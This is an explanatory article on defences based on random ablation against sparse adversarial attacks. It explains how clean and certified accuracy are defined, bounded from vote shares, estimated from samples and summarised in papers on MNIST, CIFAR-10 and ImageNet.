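# Clean accuracy and certified accuracy in defences based on random ablation

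## Random ablation, majority votes and the two accuracies

Random ablation protects a classifier, a program that assigns a label to an input, against an attacker who alters a small part of that input. The defence hides most of the input at random, labels what remains, repeats this many times and returns the label with the most votes. An attacker who alters only a few pixels, words or bytes can affect only the few votes in which an altered part is visible. If the winning label leads by enough votes, a short calculation proves that the attacker cannot change the result.

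Two percentages describe how well a defence based on random ablation works. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that it labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it labels correctly with a proof that an attack of a given size cannot change the label. Both are usually lower than the accuracy of an ordinary classifier, because making the proof possible reduces accuracy.

### Adversarial examples and the sparse attack

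An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately and slightly altered so that a classifier gets it wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term for imperceptible changes to a photograph that alter a network's prediction. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) repeats a common illustration in which a network correctly labels a picture of a panda but mislabels a second picture that looks identical to the human eye. The 2013 experiments also showed that images altered to fool one network often fool another trained on different data, so an attacker does not always need access to the target network.

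A threat model specifies what the attacker may change. Many papers assume the attacker can shift every pixel by a tiny amount. In the sparse threat model, the attacker chooses up to r of the input's d units and sets each to any value. A unit is a pixel in an image, a word in a text or a byte in a file. The number of positions at which the original and altered inputs differ is their Hamming distance, also called L0 distance in work on images.

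An attacker can make a standard network misclassify most images by changing very few pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs with 1,024 pixels each. Changing five pixels per image reduced a standard network's accuracy on the test images to 6.0%, and changing ten reduced it to 0.1%. On ImageNet, where each image had 50,176 pixels, changing 50 pixels, or about 0.1% of the image, reduced a standard network's accuracy to 3.3%.

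### Why tests against known attacks fall short

Attacking a defence and counting the inputs it still classifies correctly is the obvious way to evaluate it, but this approach has a poor record. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Some defences can now be broken without an expert. In the version that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) published that July, an ensemble of AI agents broke 37% of a set of real research defences on its own.

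Weak testing explains many of the failures, but defences still failed after testing improved. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) called for every evaluation to include an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with full knowledge of the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the published defences they examined, although nearly all of them came with an adaptive test.

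One of the thirteen was a defence against sparse attacks. It compressed each image, reconstructed it and classified the reconstruction. Its designers reported over 75% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, after 55 pixels had changed. That was implausible, because changing 25 pixels can be enough to make people read a different digit. The designers had built their adversarial images against the classifier alone, then passed them through the compression step. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked compression and classifier together, they needed to change a median of only 14.8 pixels to fool the defence, compared with about 15 for a network with no defence.

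Another of the thirteen, ME-Net, closely resembles random ablation. It discards a large fraction of the pixels at random, fills in the gaps and classifies the result once, with no vote and no proof. The threat model allowed small changes to every pixel. An attack like the one its designers had used left 35% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues reduced that to 15% by averaging over 40 random masks at each step of the attack. The main effect of dropping pixels at random had been to make the attacker's measurements noisy, and averaging removed that noise.

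An attack can fail because no adversarial example exists or because the attack missed it. Many attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a change to the input most increases the network's error. As *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out, a defence can scramble the gradient so that these attacks fail even though the adversarial examples still exist. Recent figures for sparse attacks show how much this can overstate a network's robustness. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* includes results for two networks that had been trained against one particular gradient-based attack. With 20 pixels changed, they kept between 75% and 84% accuracy under that attack, but a random search that ignores the gradient cut their accuracy to 35% and 61%.

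An attack can therefore only give an upper bound on robustness, whereas a certificate gives a lower bound. For a given input and number r, a certificate is a proof that changing any r units to any new values leaves the label the same. The proof covers every attack within the threat model, including those not yet invented. The bound can be conservative, since an input without a certificate may still have no adversarial example.

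### Hiding pixels and counting votes

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, supplied such a proof for the sparse attack on images. They count a pixel as one unit even if the attacker changes all its colour channels. Their defence uses a base classifier, a network trained to label images with most of the pixels missing. For an image of d pixels it works as follows:

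1. Choose k of the d pixels at random, with every set of k pixels equally likely.
2. Replace the other d minus k pixels with a symbol that means "no information". Black would not do, since black is a colour that a real pixel can have.
3. Label the remnant with the base classifier.
4. Repeat with fresh random choices and return the label with the most votes.

The smoothed classifier is the whole of this procedure, votes included. The number k is the retained count.

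An image of four by four pixels has d = 16. With k = 2, there are 120 ways to choose two pixels, few enough to check them all. Suppose the image shows a vertical bar, the only labels are "vertical" and "horizontal", and the base classifier returns "vertical" for 100 of the 120 remnants. The smoothed classifier then returns "vertical", with a vote share p of 100/120, or about 83%.

Now an attacker repaints one pixel. That pixel belongs to 15 of the 120 pairs. In the other 105 pairs, both visible pixels are untouched, so the base classifier receives the same remnant as before and gives it the same label. The attacker can therefore change at most 15 votes, whatever the new colour. If all 15 go from "vertical" to "horizontal", the count is 85 to 35 and the majority is still "vertical".

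If an attacker repaints two pixels, at least one of them appears in 29 of the pairs, and the worst possible count is 71 to 49. With three repainted pixels, the number of affected pairs rises to 42 and the worst count becomes 58 to 62. The certified radius of this image is therefore 2. Repainting three pixels might still leave the prediction unchanged in practice, since the attacker would have to switch nearly all 42 of those votes to the wrong class.

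This argument holds however the base classifier works. Even an attacker who knows every weight in the network can affect only the votes from remnants that contain a changed pixel. Each pixel appears in a share k/d of the remnants, which is one in eight here and would be one in four with four visible pixels instead of two. Clean accuracy and certified accuracy are linked through k, because showing the base classifier more of the image makes its task easier but also lets the attacker affect more votes.

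Real images have too many possible remnants to list. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi kept 45 of the 784 pixels and estimated the vote shares from 10,000 random ablations. Their method returned no label when the sample left it unclear which class had the most votes.

### From added noise to hidden pixels

Classifying many random versions of an input and taking a vote is called randomised smoothing. It is older than ablation, and its first form added noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, credit Lecuyer and colleagues with proposing it as a provable defence and Li and colleagues with a stronger guarantee. They proved the exact guarantee for Gaussian (bell-curve) noise added to every pixel. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, the noisy copies of the original and altered images are nearly indistinguishable, so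 the votes must be nearly the same.

The trade-off between the two accuracies already appeared in Cohen and colleagues' results. They measured the size of an attack by Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes. With light noise on ImageNet, clean accuracy was 67% and certified accuracy at distance 0.5 was 49%. With noise four times as strong, the proofs extended to distance 3.0, where certified accuracy was 12%, but clean accuracy fell to 44%.

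Euclidean distance suits attacks that change many pixels slightly but not sparse attacks, because turning a single pixel from black to white in one colour channel already produces a distance of 1.0. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would give guarantees against other kinds of attack. In 2019, Lee and colleagues tried noise that kept each pixel with a fixed probability and otherwise gave it a random value. Their base classifier could not distinguish the genuine pixels from the random ones. In the same year, Hosseini and colleagues dropped pixels at random as a practical defence, without a guarantee.

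Levine and Feizi posted their paper in November 2019 and published it in 2020. They hid pixels and marked them as hidden, so the base classifier could rely on the visible ones. On MNIST, at least half of the test images kept a correct label under any change to 8 pixels, compared with 4 for Lee and colleagues' random-value method. On ImageNet, the figures were 16 and 1, though Lee and colleagues had counted each colour channel separately.

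### Reading the two accuracies off ten images

An input's certified radius is the largest number of changed units for which there is a proof that the prediction stays the same. Certified accuracy at radius r is the fraction of test inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and whose certified radius is at least r.

| Image | Label returned | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 12 |
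| 2 | correct | 9 |
| 3 | correct | 8 |
| 4 | correct | 6 |
| 5 | correct | 4 |
| 6 | correct | 3 |
| 7 | correct | 1 |
| 8 | correct | 0 |
| 9 | wrong | 5 |
| 10 | wrong | 0 |

Eight of the ten labels are correct, so clean accuracy is 80%. Certified accuracy at radius 0 is also 80%, because the attacker can't change anything. (The two are equal when the vote counts are exact, but can differ slightly when the votes are sampled.) At radius 3, images 1 to 6 qualify, so certified accuracy is 60%. At radius 8, only images 1 to 3 qualify, so it is 30%. Image 9 never counts because its prediction, though provably stable, is wrong.

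Certified accuracy never rises as the radius grows. A proof that covers eight changed pixels in an image also covers three, so every image that counts at radius 8 also counts at radius 3. Certified accuracy at radius r is a lower bound on the classifier's accuracy when an attacker changes up to r pixels in every test image in the most damaging way possible.

Papers often reduce the curve to one number. Levine and Feizi report the median certified robustness, the largest radius at which certified accuracy is at least 50%. For the ten images above, the median is 4. A second defence that labelled only five of the ten correctly, each with a radius of exactly 4, would have the same median, but its clean accuracy would be 50% instead of 80%, and its certified accuracy at radius 8 would be zero instead of 30%. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*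 (2024) treats the median as a small part of the curve. *AdaptDel* (2025), a study of text classifiers, also warns against summarising certified accuracy in a single number.

### Three figures for unattacked images

Even before any attack, a paper on random ablation may report three different accuracies. The results of Levine and Feizi on CIFAR-10, with 75 of the 1,024 pixels retained, keep them apart:

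| Model | What it labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | the whole image, once | 93.02% |
| Base classifier | a single ablated copy | 74.08% |
| Smoothed classifier | the image, by vote over many ablated copies | 78.25% |

Only the 78.25% figure is the defence's clean accuracy. It counts abstentions as errors, and the smoothed classifier abstained on 0.93% of the images.

The vote is more accurate than the base classifier because the correct label only has to get more votes than any other label. Suppose 40% of the remnants of an image get the correct label and the wrong votes are spread over the nine other classes. The base classifier is then right 40% of the time on that image, while the smoothed classifier may well be right. Voting can also hurt, because if the other 60% all get the same wrong label, the smoothed classifier is wrong. On CIFAR-10, voting raised accuracy overall,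 most of all when little of the image was visible. The smoothed classifier was almost 11 points more accurate than its base classifier with 25 retained pixels, and about 2 points more accurate with 150.

On unattacked images, the defence lowers accuracy by 14.8 points, measured from the undefended model to the smoothed classifier. Measuring to the base classifier instead would overstate the loss as 18.9 points. But the smoothed classifier labelled at least half of the test images correctly with a proof that no change to seven pixels would alter the label. The undefended model has no such proof, and changing five pixels reduced a similar network's accuracy to 6.0%.

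## How a vote share becomes a guarantee

In the four-by-four example, an attacker who changed two pixels could affect 29 of the 120 votes, too few to overturn a count of 100 to 20. The same reasoning works for inputs of any size. It depends on Δ (delta), the largest share of the votes that an attacker can affect by changing r units.

### The share of votes an attacker can affect

Write C(d, k) for the number of ways to choose k units from d, all of them equally likely. A set misses every changed unit if all its members come from the d − r unchanged ones, and there are C(d − r, k) such sets. A random remnant therefore shows no changed unit with probability C(d − r, k)/C(d, k), and shows at least one with probability

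Δ = 1 − C(d − r, k) / C(d, k).

Levine and Feizi proved that no label's vote share can rise or fall by more than Δ. Any label's vote share on the original input can be written as p = a + b, where a comes from remnants that show no changed unit and b from remnants that show at least one. On the altered input, its share is p′ = a + b′.

Part a is the same in both sums, because a remnant that shows no changed unit keeps its label. Parts b and b′ each lie between 0 and Δ, because remnants that show a changed unit make up a share Δ of all remnants. Therefore p′ − p equals b′ − b, which lies between −Δ and Δ.

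The bound also covers smaller attacks, since changing fewer than r units gives a smaller Δ. For the four-by-four image, the formula gives 15/120 for one repainted pixel, 29/120 for two and 42/120 for three, which match the shares counted earlier.

Δ is easier to calculate by hand if one takes the changed units one at a time. The first is hidden with probability (d − k)/d. If it is hidden, the second is hidden with probability (d − k − 1)/(d − 1), and so on. Multiplying r of these fractions gives the probability that the remnant shows none of the changed units. For small attacks, Δ is close to k·r/d because, as *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) explains, the defence has k chances to pick a changed pixel, and r of the d pixels are changed.

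Some defences hide each unit independently with a fixed probability h instead of keeping exactly k. All r changed units are then hidden with probability h^r, so Δ = 1 − h^r. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) derives this form for classifiers of networks such as citation graphs, and *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same bound for masked text. The two ways of hiding units give nearly equal values of Δ. On MNIST with eight changed pixels, keeping exactly 45 of the 784 pixels gives Δ = 0.378, while keeping each pixel with probability 45/784 gives 0.377. The formula for Δ changes if the defence deletes units instead of hiding them, or if the attacker can only change one contiguous patch, but the argument stays the same.

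### Two conditions for a certificate

Let p now be the vote share of the leading label. The simpler test is the majority condition:

p − Δ > 1/2.

If the leading label would keep more than half of the votes after losing Δ, no other label can overtake it.

The margin condition also uses the runner-up's share, s:

p − Δ > s + Δ.

In the worst case, every vote that the attacker can affect moves from the leader to the runner-up. This shrinks the lead by 2Δ, so the original lead must be larger than 2Δ. Every other label starts with fewer votes than the runner-up and can gain no more than Δ, so it cannot win either.

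With only two labels, s equals 1 − p and the two conditions are the same. With more labels, the margin condition can certify inputs that the majority condition cannot. Suppose the correct label for a digit receives 80% of the votes, the runner-up receives 3%, and the other eight labels share the rest. With Δ = 0.378, the correct label could fall to 42.2%, which fails the majority condition. But the runner-up could rise only to 40.8%, so the prediction is still safe.

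Levine and Feizi nevertheless used the majority condition in their experiments. It requires a bound on only one vote share. The margin condition requires simultaneous bounds on the vote shares of all the labels, which can make the estimates less precise when there are many labels.

### Eight changed pixels on MNIST

Suppose the defence keeps 45 of an MNIST image's 784 pixels and the attacker changes eight. The probability that all eight are hidden is

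739/784 × 738/783 × 737/782 × … × 732/777 ≈ 0.622.

Δ is therefore about 0.378, so the majority condition requires the correct label to have more than 87.8% of the votes. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images at this radius. On those images, the base classifier therefore recognised the digit in more than 87.8% of remnants, each showing less than 6% of the image.

Now suppose the defence keeps 100 pixels. The eight fractions run from 684/784 to 677/777, and their product is about 0.334, so Δ is about 0.666. Even if every remnant of the original image received the correct label, that vote could not rule out an attack that reduces the label's share to 33.4% and gives the other 66.6% to a single wrong label.

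The table gives Δ for several sizes of attack, with the vote share that the correct label must exceed under the majority condition.

| Changed pixels (r) | Δ, k = 45 | Share needed, k = 45 | Δ, k = 100 | Share needed, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.057 | 55.7% | 0.128 | 62.8% |
| 2 | 0.112 | 61.2% | 0.239 | 73.9% |
| 4 | 0.211 | 71.1% | 0.421 | 92.1% |
| 5 | 0.256 | 75.6% | 0.495 | 99.5% |
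| 8 | 0.378 | 87.8% | 0.666 | impossible |
| 11 | 0.480 | 98.0% | 0.779 | impossible |
| 12 | 0.511 | impossible | 0.808 | impossible |

To certify a prediction against four changed pixels, a base classifier given 100 pixels must be right on more than 92.1% of remnants, compared with 71.1% for one given 45. The extra accuracy from using more pixels can outweigh the greater chance of including a changed one when the attack is very small, but not when it changes eight pixels, even if the classifier is right on every remnant.

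### The maximum certifiable radius

Once Δ reaches one half, even a unanimous vote fails the majority condition, because 1 − Δ is no longer above one half. It also fails the margin condition, because a runner-up that starts with no votes could tie with the top class. The maximum certifiable radius is therefore the largest r for which Δ is below one half. This radius depends only on d and k, so a better base classifier cannot increase it.

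A short formula comes close to the exact value. Δ is below one half when all the changed units are hidden with probability above one half. That probability is a product of r fractions, none larger than 1 − k/d, so it is at most (1 − k/d)^r. This in turn is at most e^(−rk/d), where e is about 2.718. For e^(−rk/d) to exceed one half, r must be smaller than the natural logarithm of 2 times d/k:

r < 0.693 · d/k.

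Each step of this derivation overstates the probability slightly, so the true maximum never exceeds the formula's value.

| Dataset | Units (d) | Retained (k) | Share visible | 0.693 · d/k | Maximum certifiable radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 45 | 5.7% | 12.1 | 11 |
| MNIST | 784 | 100 | 12.8% | 5.4 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 75 | 7.3% | 9.5 | 9 |
| ImageNet | 50,176 | 500 | 1.0% | 69.6 | 69 |
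| ImageNet | 50,176 | 1,000 | 2.0% | 34.8 | 34 |
| ImageNet | 50,176 | 2,000 | 4.0% | 17.4 | 17 |

To guarantee robustness against twice as many changed units, a defence must show the base classifier about half as much of the input. Exchanging k and r leaves Δ unchanged in the exact formula too. To certify any MNIST image against eight changed pixels, a defence can keep at most 64 pixels, because keeping 65 raises Δ to 0.501.

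Dividing both sides of the formula by d gives r/d < 0.693/k, where r/d is the fraction of the input that the attacker changes. The fraction that a defence can certify therefore depends on the number of visible units, not the size of the input. A guarantee against changes to 1% of the units allows at most 69 visible units, and in a large image, 69 scattered pixels may be far too few to recognise anything. This is why the ImageNet radii in the table, though larger in pixels than those for MNIST, cover a much smaller part of the image. With 1,000 pixels visible, the maximum radius of 34 pixels is about 0.07% of the image, compared with 1.4% for MNIST at k = 45.

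When a defence hides each unit independently with probability h, Scholten and colleagues express the limit as a minimum for h. Certifying r units requires h to be greater than the r-th root of one half. For eight units, each must be hidden more than 91.7% of the time.

Gaussian noise has no such limit. Scholten and colleagues point out that the certificate of Cohen and colleagues would have an infinite radius if the base classifier gave every noisy copy the same label. Gaussian noise can turn either the original or the altered image into any noisy copy, although some copies are much less likely than others, so a unanimous vote on the original means that the vote on the altered image is unanimous for the same label. Ablation never gives the base classifier a pixel value that the input does not contain, so the vote on the original provides no information about remnants that contain the attacker's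 values. According to *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023), the two kinds of certificate differ in general because ablation does not test the base classifier on the entire input space.

### Why vote shares alone cannot prove more

The proof of the certificate assumes that the attacker wins every vote that shows a changed unit. Real classifiers are seldom so fragile, which suggests that a cleverer proof might give a larger radius from the same votes. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Tight L0-Norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that this is impossible for predictions of a single label. (The k in their title counts the labels returned, not the visible units.)

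Their theorem concerns the largest radius that satisfies the margin condition. If the attacker changes one more unit, there is a base classifier that has the observed vote shares on the original input but whose smoothed prediction changes or ends in a tie. A proof that uses only the vote shares would have to cover that classifier, so it cannot certify the extra unit. The theorem assumes that the bounds on the vote shares are consistent with one another and that k plus the certified radius is less than d. For predictions of several labels, such as top-3, the theorem shows that the radius could be improved by at most one unit.

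The proof constructs the damaging classifier by sorting all possible remnants into three groups:

- **Original only:** remnants that show at least one targeted unit with its original value. They make up a share Δ of the original input's remnants.
- **Altered only:** remnants that show at least one changed unit with its new value. They make up a share Δ of the altered input's remnants.
- **Common:** remnants that show no changed unit and so can come from either input.

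The damaging classifier gives the leading label to every remnant in the original-only group and to just enough common remnants to reach the observed share p. It gives the runner-up's label to every remnant in the altered-only group and to just enough common remnants to reach its observed share s. Its vote shares on the original input therefore match the observed ones. On the altered input, the leader's share falls to p − Δ because its original-only votes are gone, and the runner-up's share rises to s + Δ. If the margin condition fails, the leader loses or ties.

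The four-by-four image, with its 100 votes for "vertical" and 20 for "horizontal", shows this in whole numbers. If the attacker repaints three pixels, 42 of the original remnants show at least one of them and 78 show none. Suppose the damaging classifier returns "vertical" on all 42 and on 58 of the 78, and "horizontal" on the other 20, which gives the original image the same 100 votes to 20. After the attack, it returns "horizontal" on all 42 remnants that show a repainted pixel, so "horizontal" wins by 62 votes to 58. The worst case in the earlier calculation can therefore occur.

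Jia and colleagues derived their certificate with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best way to tell two probability distributions apart. They used it to find the worst case for the leading class, in which as many of its votes as possible come from remnants that only the original input can produce. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* calls the result tighter than Levine and Feizi's certificate. The improvement comes from rounding, because a vote share must be a whole number of remnants divided by C(d, k), and a bound that falls between two possible values can be tightened to the next one. This could matter with 120 remnants, but an MNIST image with 45 visible pixels has about 4 × 10^73, so rounding barely changes the bound. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Jia and colleagues found negligible differences between the two methods'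 certified accuracies.

### What knowledge of the classifier could add

The tightness theorem applies only when a proof treats the base classifier as unknown. Jia and colleagues themselves suggested using information about the base classifier to certify larger radii. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) defines a "perfect" certificate as the tightest bound available with full information about the classifier. The gap between that bound and an ordinary certificate comes from ignoring how the classifier works.

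In *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) measured this gap for their random-value method. They used MNIST images reduced to pure black and white, so that a changed pixel could take only one new value, and tried every possible attack on one or two pixels.

| Changed pixels | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under exhaustive search |
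|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 77.4% | 92.6% |

At two pixels, the certificate failed to cover about 15% of all images even though no attack could have broken them. Some of this gap comes from the certificate's reliance on sampled votes and a majority test, rather than from ignoring the classifier. The figures do not apply directly to ablation, but they show how far a real network can be from the worst case. Exhaustive search cannot replace a certificate at larger radii, because an MNIST image has 306,936 pairs of pixels but about 3 × 10^18 sets of eight.

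Simple classifiers allow faster exact methods. Lee and colleagues studied decision trees, which classify an input through a branching series of questions, and let each tree use any input feature only once. An attack on one branch then doesn't affect the calculation for another, so an algorithm can find the worst attack exactly by combining the worst cases of smaller branches. Deep networks have no comparably simple structure. On a dataset of molecules described by 1,024 yes-or-no features, the trees' exact lower bound on the vote share differed from the general one by an average of 0.358 for one changed feature and 0.402 for two, which can easily determine whether a prediction keeps its majority.

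Knowing how information travels through a model can also strengthen the guarantee, even without knowing the values of its weights. Scholten and colleagues studied graph neural networks, which label each node of a network using information passed along its links. Their defence randomly hides nodes and deletes links. A changed node can then affect a vote only if it is visible and a path of surviving links connects it to the target, the node being labelled. In one of their settings, each node was hidden with probability 0.794 and each link deleted with probability 0.31. Hiding nodes alone gives a maximum certifiable radius of three nodes. If the attacker controls only nodes two links away, each with a single path to the target, the probability that a changed node can affect the vote is 0.69 × 0.69 × 0.206, or about 0.098, and the maximum rises to six.

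Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, observed that a label can lose only the votes it has. Let β be the label's share of the votes among remnants of the original text that show at least one targeted word. The label can then lose at most β·Δ, which is less than Δ whenever β is below 1.

β depends on which words the attacker targets. Zeng and colleagues estimated β by averaging over randomly chosen words and then replaced it with the overall vote share p. β equals p when averaged over all possible choices of words, but an attacker can choose the words for which β is highest. In a film review whose only positive word is "love", the remnants that show "love" may nearly all be classified as positive, so β for that word would be close to 1.

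This substitution can certify too large a radius, as the four-by-four image shows. With β replaced by p, the majority condition becomes p·(1 − Δ) > 1/2. For three repainted pixels, the left side is 0.833 × 0.65, or about 0.54, so the image would appear to be certified at radius three. Yet the damaging classifier described above produces the same 100 votes to 20 and loses by 58 to 62 after three pixels change, because its β is 1 on the remnants that show a targeted pixel. Radii calculated with the average are therefore estimates. They would be guarantees only if they were calculated with a β that holds for every choice of r words.

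## How the two accuracies are estimated from samples

A real image has too many possible remnants to classify them all, so a defence has to estimate the vote shares from a random sample. The sample can overstate a label's share, so the certificate replaces the leading label's estimated share with a lower figure that the true share is very unlikely to fall below.

### Two batches of votes

Levine and Feizi took their sampling procedure from Cohen and colleagues, who had designed it for Gaussian noise. With ablation it has four steps:

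1. Classify 1,000 random ablations of the image and note which label gets the most votes.
2. Classify 10,000 fresh ablations and count the votes for that label.
3. Turn the count into a lower confidence bound on the label's true share.
4. Find the largest r for which the bound minus Δ is still above one half. This is the certified radius.

The label with the most votes in a sample often leads partly by chance, so estimating its share from the same votes would tend to overstate it. Estimating the share from a second batch of fresh votes removes this bias. If the label chosen from the first batch is not the true leader, its true share is at most one half, so the lower bound computed from the second batch will rarely exceed one half.

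The bound in step 3 comes from the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to bound an unknown proportion. At 95% confidence, the bound is the proportion at which a count at least as high as the observed one would occur 5% of the time.

Suppose 9,500 of the 10,000 votes for an MNIST image go to the correct label, with 45 pixels retained. The lower bound on that label's true share is about 0.946. A certified radius of 9 requires a share above 0.914, and a radius of 10 requires more than 0.948, so the image gets a radius of 9. If the true share were known to be 0.95, the radius would be 10, so estimating the share from samples reduces the radius by one pixel. With 95,000 correct votes out of 100,000, the bound would rise to about 0.949 and the radius would be 10.

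### Abstention and the gap at radius 0

Clean accuracy is estimated with a different test. To predict a label, the smoothed classifier tests whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced the split between the counts of the two leading labels. If it could, the classifier abstains, and Levine and Feizi count the abstention as an error.

A label can pass this test with far less than half of the votes. If the correct label gets 4,500 votes out of 10,000 and the runner-up gets 2,000, the classifier returns the correct label with confidence. But the certification procedure requires a lower bound above one half, so it issues no certificate, even at radius 0. The image counts towards clean accuracy but not towards certified accuracy at any radius.

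Clean accuracy can be much higher than certified accuracy. With only ten pixels retained on MNIST, clean accuracy was 74.90%, but fewer than half of the images had a certificate for one changed pixel. One pixel affects 1.3% of the votes in that setting, so at least about a quarter of the images must have received the correct label with no more than roughly 52% of the votes.

Papers also differ in how they measure accuracy without an attack. Jia and colleagues use certified accuracy at radius 0, which can understate the vote's accuracy. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) applies Gaussian smoothing to language models that classify network traffic. On the hardest dataset, one model abstained on 78% of inputs, yet its reported accuracy was 36%. The two figures add up to more than 100% because Li counts a correct leading label even when the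 procedure abstains. Under Levine and Feizi's convention, the accuracy could not have exceeded 22%.

On unattacked images, abstention is usually rare if the sample is large. Levine and Feizi report an abstention rate of 0.45% on MNIST with 45 retained pixels. In an ImageNet experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the rate fell from 12% with 100 votes to 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

### What the guarantee covers

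The certificate applies to a vote over every possible remnant. A working system uses only a sample of them, so it may abstain on an attacked image even when the attack is within the certified radius.

For the MNIST image with a lower bound of 0.946 and a certified radius of 9, an attack on nine pixels would, in the worst case, reduce the correct label's share of the vote to about 53%. The lead would still be clear in a sample of 10,000 votes, but a split of 53 to 47 in a sample of 100 could easily come from a tie, so the system would abstain. If the image had only just qualified for its radius, the ideal vote after the attack could be 50.1% to 49.9%, which is too close to call even with 10,000 votes. Cohen and colleagues noted that an attacker could exploit this to force abstentions. They suggested certifying a smaller radius, within which the leading label keeps a fixed margin over the others.

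The certificate can also be wrong, because the lower bound is occasionally higher than the true share. At 95% confidence, this happens for at most 5% of samples, which allows up to 500 false certificates on average over the 10,000 images of the MNIST test set. The real number is probably much smaller, since a bound that is slightly too high often gives the same radius as the true share.

Cohen and colleagues allowed a failure rate of 0.1% and called the result "approximate" certified accuracy. They also gave a correction that turns it into a lower bound for the whole test set, and found that it made a negligible difference when the failure rate was small. Levine and Feizi repeated their MNIST and ImageNet certifications at the same 0.1% rate, with 100 votes to choose the label and 100,000 to bound its share. The median radii stayed at 8 pixels for MNIST and 16 for ImageNet.

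### A better estimator on the same networks

Levine and Feizi chose the majority condition to avoid bounding every label's share at once. Jia and colleagues tested whether bounding them all gives better results. They used SimuEM, which divides the permitted failure rate equally among the labels and calculates a Clopper–Pearson bound for each.

Suppose that, out of 10,000 votes on an MNIST image, 8,000 go to the correct label, 300 to the runner-up, and the rest to the other eight labels. At 95% confidence, the single bound is about 0.793, which certifies the image against changes to five pixels. If the 5% failure rate is split among the ten labels, the correct label's lower bound falls to 0.789, but the runner-up's upper bound is only about 0.035, and the gap between them is large enough to certify seven pixels.

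Jia and colleagues compared the two estimators on 500 test images from each dataset, with 100,000 votes per image and 99.9% confidence. They retained 50 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet. The last column shows the result when the classifier returns three labels instead of one.

| Dataset | Changed pixels | Single bound | Separate bounds | Separate bounds, top-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 70.4% | 74.6% | 88.6% |
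| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 61.0% | 63.6% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 60.2% | 63.4% | 74.0% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 58.6% | 60.8% | 69.2% |

Separate bounds raised certified accuracy by 2 to 4 points with the same networks. The gain appeared even on ImageNet, where SimuEM had to divide the failure rate among 1,000 labels. The statistical method, rather than hiding pixels, therefore caused part of the apparent loss of accuracy from certification in earlier results.

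For its text classifiers, *AdaptDel* splits the failure rate in two and bounds the probabilities of only the leading label and the runner-up, which it identifies from a separate batch of votes. If the batch used for the bounds gives a different leader or runner-up, the input gets a certified radius of 0.

### Counting three labels

A top-3 prediction counts as correct if the true label is among the three labels returned. To remove the true label from the list, an attacker must raise three other labels to at least its share of the votes, and so must divide the captured votes among them.

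Let S be the combined share of the three strongest rivals. After the attack they hold at most S + Δ between them, so the weakest of the three holds at most a third of that. The true label, whose share was p, therefore stays on the list if

p − Δ > (S + Δ)/3.

In their full theorem, Jia and colleagues make similar calculations for the weakest of these rivals and for the weakest two, and use whichever calculation gives the largest radius.

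For example, suppose the true label of an ImageNet image has 50% of the votes and the next three labels have 20%, 10% and 5%. With 1,000 retained pixels and exact vote shares, the margin condition guarantees that the true label stays in first place for up to 8 changed pixels. The top-3 condition guarantees that it stays in the top three for up to 16. If the vote is unanimous, the limits are 34 pixels for the margin condition and 68 for the top-3 condition.

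Top-3 accuracy is easier to achieve than top-1 accuracy, so the rise from 60.8% to 69.2% on ImageNet does not mean that the defence has become more robust. On CIFAR-10, three random guesses include the right label 30% of the time, compared with 10% for one guess. The loss in top-3 accuracy caused by the defence should therefore be measured against the top-3 accuracy of an undefended model.

### One number for a whole curve

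The median certified radius depends on how a paper treats misclassified images. Levine and Feizi count them as failures at every radius. If two of five images are misclassified and the others have certified radii of 1, 2 and 3, the median is 1. Leaving out the misclassified images would raise it to 2.

On ImageNet, with 1,000 retained pixels, the median certified radius was 16 pixels over all images but 33 over the 61% that the defence labelled correctly. The maximum certifiable radius was 34, so the defence certified half of the correctly labelled images almost as far as the method allows, though that half makes up only about 30% of the test set.

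The two medians can also rank defences in opposite orders. Retaining 500 pixels instead of 1,000 almost doubled the median over correctly labelled images, to 63, but lowered the median over all images from 16 to 0. Clean accuracy with 500 pixels was 52.75%, so only a few of the correctly labelled images had to lack a certificate for the overall median to fall to 0. The overall median is therefore not very informative for a defence whose accuracy is near 50%, and the median over correctly labelled images doesn't reflect how many images the defence mislabels.

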